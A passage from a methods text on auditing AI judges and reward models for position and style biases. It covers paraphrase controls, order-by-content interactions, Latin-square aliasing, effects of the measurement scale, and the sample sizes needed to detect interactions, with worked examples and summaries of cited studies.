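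The harmless edit has to be similar in size to the targeted edit, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical decision, paraphrases that altered 5% of tokens changed 6% of answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the size of the targeted edit and reanalysed a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for expressive language on the smaller of two models. Repeating the original prompt would have been too weak a control because it measures only the model's sampling noise. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than that noise, but 12 of those were indistinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing.

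Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found a similar baseline in decisions about matters such as loans and hiring, where changing only punctuation or one synonym reversed about 5% of verdicts. Changing a source's prestige reversed 5.8% on average, barely more than the baseline, but it reversed 22.6% of verdicts on investment recommendations.

Both studies tested general language models making decisions, but reward models are sensitive to harmless edits too. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased the question and both answers, a conventionally trained reward model lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy, depending on the category. A reversed preference after a style rewrite is therefore weak evidence of a style bias. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust. On difficult chat questions, its average loss across all the edits they tried fell from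 16.6 points to 8.7, but its accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Double rewriting cancels side effects that every rewrite shares, such as corrected spelling, but each score still varies somewhat at random. This variation largely cancels in an average of signed differences over many answers, but not in a count of reversals or in the share of edits that pass a test. Signed averages can also reveal effects that counts almost miss. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in professional biographies from male to female, the log-odds that a model chose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, but the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases.

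An auditor can combine the two controls by having the reward model score three versions of each answer: one with the feature, one without it, and a paraphrase of the second that changes about as many words as adding the feature does. The average score difference between the first two versions estimates the effect of the feature, and the difference between the last two shows how far a harmless edit moves the score. The test treats each answer as one unit. If the paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, harmless edits will seem to move the score more than they do, which may hide a real bias. A null result therefore doesn't prove that the reward model ignores style.

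## How can interactions between order and content be detected?

An order effect interacts with content when its size or direction depends on the material being judged or the judge's instructions. To detect an interaction, the auditor must measure the order effect separately under different conditions and compare the results. An average over all items can miss the interaction, because a judge that favours the first slot on some items and the second on others may look unbiased overall.

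### A difference of differences

The order effect under one condition is an answer's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. The interaction is the difference between two such differences. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the win rates in the first and second slots, the interaction between order and rubric is

$$I = (p_{1,\text{strict}} - p_{2,\text{strict}}) - (p_{1,\text{neutral}} - p_{2,\text{neutral}})$$

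In the first canal and railway example, asking for an explanation cut the order effect from 30 percentage points to 10, so the interaction was 20 points.

Several interactions are plausible in AI judges. A small bias towards one position can reverse the verdict on a close pair but not on one with a clear winner. Long answers put more text between the start of the first answer and the verdict, which could strengthen a preference for whichever answer the judge read last. Under a strict rubric, the judge may treat the first answer as the standard the second has to beat.

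The usual statistical correction does not account for interactions between order and content. The order term that Cai and colleagues add to the Bradley-Terry model is a single number for each judge, so it assumes that the judge favours a slot equally strongly on every pair.

### Opposite biases that cancel

If a judge favours the first slot by 30 points on half its items and the second slot by 30 points on the other half, its average order effect is zero even though the effect on every item is large.

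Real judges come close to this pattern. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash always gave the same verdict when they repeated a prompt from MT-Bench. Swapping the order of the responses reversed its verdict on 33% of pairs, but its preference fairness was only 0.07, so it chose the second slot both times on about 20% of pairs and the first slot both times on about 13%. Because its verdicts showed no randomness, the reversals in both directions mean that its bias differed between pairs, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's may have on SummEval.

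*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model compared texts in replications of political-science studies. Swapping the order reversed the model's choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second statement by 3.6 points on average in the first study, while the average bias in the other was 0.3 points. Random variation explains little of this, because repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the order effect seems to depend on the question. Order made little practical difference to the final scores, which correlated at 0.98 between the two orders.

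Tests with identical answers can also miss an interaction. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges when both answers were the same. But when GPT-4o judged real pairs from LLMBar in both orders and disagreements counted as ties, its agreement with the correct labels fell from 73% to 62%, because many verdicts that were right in one order changed in the other. Soumik calls this position sensitivity, to distinguish it from a general preference for a slot. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, judges tied on identical plain answers, but gaps between the two orders appeared once one answer had citations.

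### Measuring the order effect item by item

The most direct design judges every pair several times in each order. Let $\hat p_{i1}$ be the share of calls that answer A wins on pair *i* when it comes first, and $\hat p_{i2}$ its share when it comes second, with *R* calls in each order. The pair's estimated order effect is

$$d_i = \hat p_{i1} - \hat p_{i2}$$

If ties aren't allowed, a positive $d_i$ means the judge favours the first slot, whichever answer the auditor calls A.

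These estimates vary between pairs even if the true order effect is always the same, because each rests on a limited number of calls. The calls themselves show how much variation to expect. For pair *i*, the noise variance is approximately

$$v_i = \frac{\hat p_{i1}(1-\hat p_{i1}) + \hat p_{i2}(1-\hat p_{i2})}{R-1}$$

Subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance of the order effects leaves an estimate of how much the true effects vary:

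$$\hat\tau^2 = S_d^2 - \bar v$$

The auditor treats a negative result as zero. The invented data below come from six pairs with ten calls in each order.

| Pair | A wins when first | A wins when second | Order effect | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | +0.4 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | +0.2 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | +0.3 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | −0.3 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | −0.4 | 0.044 |
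| 6 | 6 | 8 | −0.2 | 0.044 |

The average order effect is exactly zero. Subtracting the average noise variance of 0.044 from the observed variance of 0.116 leaves 0.072, so the true order effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.27, or 27 percentage points.

To test whether the effects vary more than noise allows, the auditor can divide each squared distance from the average effect by that pair's noise variance and add up the results:

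$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(d_i - \bar d)^2}{v_i}$$

The average $\bar d$ gives more weight to pairs with less noise. If every pair had the same order effect, *Q* would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of pairs. Here *Q* is 13.4 with five degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The approximation is rough with only ten calls per order, and it fails when a judge gives the same verdict every time, because the noise variance is then zero. The earlier permutation test on squared gaps can't isolate an interaction, because a judge that favoured the first slot equally on every pair would also fail it.

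This design needs at least two calls per order, because noise can't be measured from a single call. The amount of noise varies by model. Wang and colleagues compared two runs of the same film-review prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then compared runs with the rating scale in its usual and reversed orders. For GPT-5.4, 5% of classifications changed between identical runs and 10% between the two scales. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 16% and 21%, and the difference wasn't significant. Order changed significantly more classifications than noise did for six of the ten models. The other four all showed order effects when the researchers removed the random sampling, so noise probably hid the effect.

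With many items and repeats, a mixed-effects model can do the same job on the log-odds scale. *What Gets Cited* (2026) offers a template. It tested which of two sources an AI answer engine cites, crossing 17 content factors with both source orders. Its model for each factor has the form

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + u_s + v_{so}$$

*X* is +0.5 when the source expected to win comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so $\beta_1$ is the average order effect. The term $u_s$ lets each scenario favour one source. The term $v_{so}$ lets each scenario respond differently to each order, so the order effect in scenario *s* is $\beta_1 + v_{s1} - v_{s2}$. If the *v* terms have a standard deviation of 0.5, the order effects have a standard deviation of 0.71, since the variances add. An auditor can use the same model for a judge by replacing scenarios with pairs of answers.

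### Relating order effects to features of the items

Once the order effects are known to vary, the auditor can look for features that predict them. The usual method is a regression of $d_i$ on features such as the quality gap between the answers and their difference in length:

$$d_i = a + b_1\,\text{gap}_i + b_2\,\text{length}_i + e_i$$

The regression can show where the bias is strongest but not why. Pairs with a small quality gap may also have harder questions, longer answers or answers written by the same model, and any of these could be responsible. Adding more features to the regression accounts only for those the auditor thought to measure.

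In the best-known analysis of this kind, Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose with the quality gap for every judge on both benchmarks, while the lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had little influence. The direction of the bias was less closely related to the quality gap. The preference fairness of the GPT judges stayed near zero at every gap, while Claude and the Gemini Pro models became fairer as the gap grew. The researchers chose the features after collecting the verdicts and narrowed them down by stepwise regression, which tends to make the remaining features look more important than they are.

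Their measure of quality also builds in part of the result. They took a candidate's gap as the distance of its win rate from one half and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win. If the judge is consistent on a share *c* of pairs and never ties, the win rate must lie between $(1-c)/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, so

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{c}{2}$$

A candidate with a consistency of 0.6 can't have a gap above 0.3, so low consistency produces small gaps regardless of answer quality. The conclusion is still probably right, because Feng et al. and Usami et al. also found that judges do worse on close pairs, without using the judge's verdicts to define the gap.

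Noise can also make order bias look stronger for close pairs when an auditor measures its strength, regardless of direction, by the absolute value of $d_i$. With no order effect and ten calls per order, the average absolute value would still be about 18 points for evenly matched answers but only about 7 for an answer that wins 95% of the time, because close pairs produce more random variation. Using $d_i^2 - v_i$ instead removes this distortion on average. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) takes a similar approach by reporting how many more verdicts change than chance would explain. It also separates cases in which the better answer moves to second place from those in which the worse one does.

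### Crossing order with a content factor

In a full factorial experiment, the auditor removes the ambiguity by setting the content factor and presenting every level of it in both orders, with everything else held constant. To test length, for example, the auditor needs a long and a short version of the same essay, which paired rendering provides.

The example below compares the canal essay with a fixed railway essay. Its eight prompts cover every combination of the canal essay's length (long or short), the canal essay's position (first or second) and the rubric (strict or neutral). The table gives the log-odds that the canal essay wins, with the win rate in brackets.

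| Canal essay | Rubric | First slot | Second slot | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Strict | 1.8 (86%) | 0.0 (50%) | 1.8 |
| Long | Neutral | 1.4 (80%) | 0.8 (69%) | 0.6 |
| Short | Strict | 0.4 (60%) | −0.6 (35%) | 1.0 |
| Short | Neutral | 0.0 (50%) | 0.2 (55%) | −0.2 |

Averaging the last column gives a main effect of order of 0.8. To find the interaction with the rubric, the analyst averages the order effects within each rubric and subtracts:

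$$\frac{1.8 + 1.0}{2} - \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{2} = 1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$$

The corresponding calculation for length is

$$\frac{1.8 + 0.6}{2} - \frac{1.0 - 0.2}{2} = 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$$

The judge therefore favours the first slot more under the strict rubric, and also when the canal essay is long. The strict rubric adds 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 to the order effect for the long essay and 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2 for the short one, so the three-way interaction between order, rubric and length is zero.

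With 100 calls per prompt, the standard error of each two-way interaction is about 0.3, so both would be clear, but only for this pair of essays. To generalise, the auditor would run the eight prompts on many pairs, calculate the interaction for each pair and treat each pair as one unit in a sign-flip test.

Comparing answers of different origins in both orders isn't enough to detect an interaction between order and origin. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had AI judges compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, in both orders. The first slot contributed 17.7 percentage points to the results and AI origin contributed 12.1. The design provides only two measurements, and both are needed to estimate these two effects, so it can't show whether AI videos gain more from the first slot than human ones do. But the position effect was consistent across the models that edited the videos, so there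 is no sign that it depended on which model edited them.

### When a strict rubric reversed the order effect

In a 102-item study, Usami and colleagues crossed two answer orders, which they call AB and BA, with two rubrics. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B chose the answer marked as preferred in the benchmark, which presumably comes first in AB.

| Rubric | AB | BA | BA − AB |
|---|---|---|---|
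| Neutral | 0.873 | 0.775 | −0.098 |
| Strict | 0.461 | 0.716 | +0.255 |

The interaction is 0.255 − (−0.098) = 0.353, with a corrected p-value of 0.00004. The average difference between the orders is 0.078, which wasn't significant, so an audit that averaged over the rubrics would have found no clear order effect. The strict rubric lowered the judge's success by 41 percentage points in AB but by only 6 in BA.

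Usami and colleagues caution that their test can't distinguish a real interaction from carryover between calls or drift in the service. Both seem unlikely here, because each call started without any history and all 612 calls ran on a self-hosted machine in under five minutes. The interaction is harder to interpret, because a tie counted as a failure and the strict rubric produced many ties. The judge may have declared more ties in one order than in the other, without changing which slot it favoured when it named a winner.

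The result also doesn't hold for judges in general. For Qwen3.6-35B, the same interaction was −0.059 and not significant. Two more judges later received the same questions, and the published counts imply interactions of about −0.02 for Qwen3.8 and −0.05 for gpt-oss-120b. Calls to those two judges followed a fixed schedule instead of a randomised one, so the comparison is only descriptive.

Other studies have found that the task given to the judge changes the order effect. Mikhailov and colleagues had judges compare answers on several criteria and averaged the results over the judges. On their scale, where zero means no slot preference and positive values mean a preference for the first slot, the bias was 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness, with narrow intervals that don't overlap. But the judges were only slightly more consistent on naturalness, keeping the same verdict in both orders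 65.5% of the time, against 61.9% for relevance. The average bias for naturalness was smaller partly because more reversals went towards the second slot and cancelled those towards the first. The bias was also stronger in English (0.21) than in Urdu (0.11), but that comparison is closer to a regression on a measured feature, because texts in two languages can differ in other ways.

Prompt wording can have a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced explicit instructions with minimal ones on open-weight models, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, but the share of classifications that changed when the rating scale was reversed rose by 48.8 points. They varied one factor at a time, so their experiment can't show whether minimal instructions do more harm with some labels than with others. When they combined settings that had worked well on Qwen3, the benefits carried over unevenly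 to other models, and the combination sometimes reduced one order effect while increasing another.

Soumik's results suggest that a fuller prompt can also reduce order sensitivity. On MT-Bench, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results were ties after a swap with a short prompt, compared with 12.5% with a prompt that asked for a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer disagreements between the orders. The rubric and the reasoning were introduced together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

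None of these experiments tested a reward model trained on human preferences, so the question remains open for reward models that compare answers in one prompt.

### How a Latin square can hide an interaction

Full crossing is expensive, so auditors may run only part of a factorial design. The eight prompts in the canal example split into two sets of four, each of which contains every combination of order and rubric once:

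| | Strict rubric | Neutral rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **First set** | | |
| Canal essay first | Long: 1.8 | Short: 0.0 |
| Canal essay second | Short: −0.6 | Long: 0.8 |
| **Second set** | | |
| Canal essay first | Short: 0.4 | Long: 1.4 |
| Canal essay second | Long: 0.0 | Short: 0.2 |

Each set is a 2 by 2 Latin square, with long and short once in every row and column. In the full experiment, the long essay's log-odds are 1.0 higher on average than the short one's. An auditor who runs only the first set gets

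$$\frac{1.8 + 0.8}{2} - \frac{0.0 - 0.6}{2} = 1.6$$

while the second set gives 0.4. Neither figure is a sampling error, and more calls wouldn't change it. In the first set, the long essay always appears in a combination that benefits from the interaction between order and rubric, so the analysis counts that interaction as part of the length effect. In the second set it always appears in the other combinations. Statisticians say that the two effects are aliased, which is another word for confounded. The effect of the rubric even changes sign. The strict rubric lowers the canal essay's log-odds by 0.2 on average, but the first set suggests that it raises them by 0.2.

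The same thing can happen in larger squares. Suppose a judge scores the answers of four systems to four questions, and each question gets one row of a Latin square:

| | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Fourth slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | **W** | X | Y | Z |
| Question 2 | Z | **W** | X | Y |
| Question 3 | Y | Z | **W** | X |
| Question 4 | X | Y | Z | **W** |

The four prompts cover 16 of the 64 combinations of system, question and slot. Suppose all the answers are equally good, but the judge adds two points to the first slot on question 1, the second slot on question 2, and so on. Each slot gets the bonus once, so there is no average slot effect. System W gets the bonus every time, so it appears to be two points better than the others.

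This example is an extreme case. The effects of question and slot can interact in nine independent ways (3 × 3). Three of them look exactly like differences between systems, and the other six end up in the residual, the variation the model doesn't explain. A large residual can therefore be a sign of interaction, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

Running all four rows on every question covers all 64 combinations in 16 prompts. Every system, including W, would then get the bonus on a quarter of its appearances, so the difference would disappear. An auditor who can't run that many prompts can use several squares on different questions and number the systems at random in each one. An interaction then helps different systems in different squares, so it adds noise instead of a consistent advantage. Another option is to add a second square for the same questions, which covers 32 of the 64 combinations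 and separates some of the effects that one square confounds.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) used a Latin-square design to test which of ten culturally distinct answers language models prefer, and reported position effects separately for each cultural group. It measured the association between position and selection with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and found values between 0.05 and 0.09. The paper calls these negligible and credits the Latin square, but a Latin square only balances order effects between groups and doesn't make the models less sensitive to order. Order could still matter for individual choices, since answers in the first of ten slots received 15.6% of the selections for the Confucian Asia group, rather than the 10% expected without an order effect.

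### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction can appear on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, or the reverse. In the earlier swap example, a first-slot bonus of 1.1 changed an answer's win rate by 49 percentage points when its quality gap was 0.4. With the same bonus and a gap of 3.0, the answer wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 87% when it comes second, a difference of 11 points. Order and quality gap therefore interact strongly on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, where the bonus is 1.1 for both gaps.

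Conversely, an effect that is constant in percentage points varies in log-odds. A 10-point drop from 55% to 45% is a change of 0.4 in log-odds, while a drop from 99% to 89% is a change of 2.5. The finding that judges are less consistent on close pairs therefore doesn't show that their underlying bias is stronger on those pairs, because a constant bias would produce the same pattern.

Rating scales can create false interactions too. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts from "A much better" to "B much better" into numbers from +2 to −2 to separate preference from slot bias, but warns that verdicts near the ends of the scale can distort the calculation. Suppose the judge's preference for an answer is 2 and the first slot adds 1. The judge would give +3 when the answer comes first, but the scale stops at +2. When the answer comes second, the judge gives +1. The estimated slot bias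 is then (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, half its real size. For an answer with a preference of 1, the verdicts are +2 and 0, and the estimate is correct.

Ties can also hide order effects. Zhao and colleagues tested five increasingly strict instructions on pairs in which one answer had more complete evidence. Under the strictest, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in only 2% of comparisons and called nearly all the rest ties. A judge that almost always declares a tie will show almost no order effect, so an apparent improvement under a strict rubric may only mean that the judge rarely picks a winner. An auditor should therefore report ties separately for each order and condition.

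Percentages are the appropriate scale for estimating how many verdicts will change, and log-odds for testing whether one order term is enough to correct the judge. If the order effect changes sign between conditions, the interaction remains on any scale that preserves the ranking of success rates. In the Usami study, Qwen2.5-32B did worse in BA than in AB under the neutral rubric and better under the strict one, with order differences of −0.69 and +1.08 in log-odds.

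### How much data an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. Suppose an auditor divides *N* items equally between the four combinations of order and rubric and judges each item once. With σ² for the variance of a single verdict, the main effect of order compares two halves of the data, and the interaction combines four quarters:

$$\text{Var(main effect)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

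$$\text{Var(interaction)} = 4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as much data as detecting the main effect. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as much.

Suppose the first slot adds 12.5 percentage points under the strict rubric and 7.5 under the neutral one. The main effect is the average, 10 points, and the interaction is the difference, 5 points. If verdicts are close to an even split, detecting the main effect with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 780 items, while detecting the interaction takes about 12,500. An experiment designed to measure the average order effect will therefore usually miss an interaction of this size, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that there isn't one.

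The factor of 16 doesn't apply to every interaction. If the first slot added 20 points under the strict rubric and nothing under the neutral one, the main effect would again be 10 points, but the interaction would be 20 points and would take no more data to detect than the main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as Qwen2.5-32B's would take only about 190 items, even with one verdict per item.

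Judging every item under all four conditions is much more efficient, because differences between items cancel. If repeated calls on the same item under the same condition have a variance of 0.05, instead of the 0.25 used above, detecting the 5-point interaction takes about 630 items and 2,500 calls. This assumes the interaction is the same for every item. If it varies, the auditor needs more items, and more calls on the existing items can't make up for having too few.
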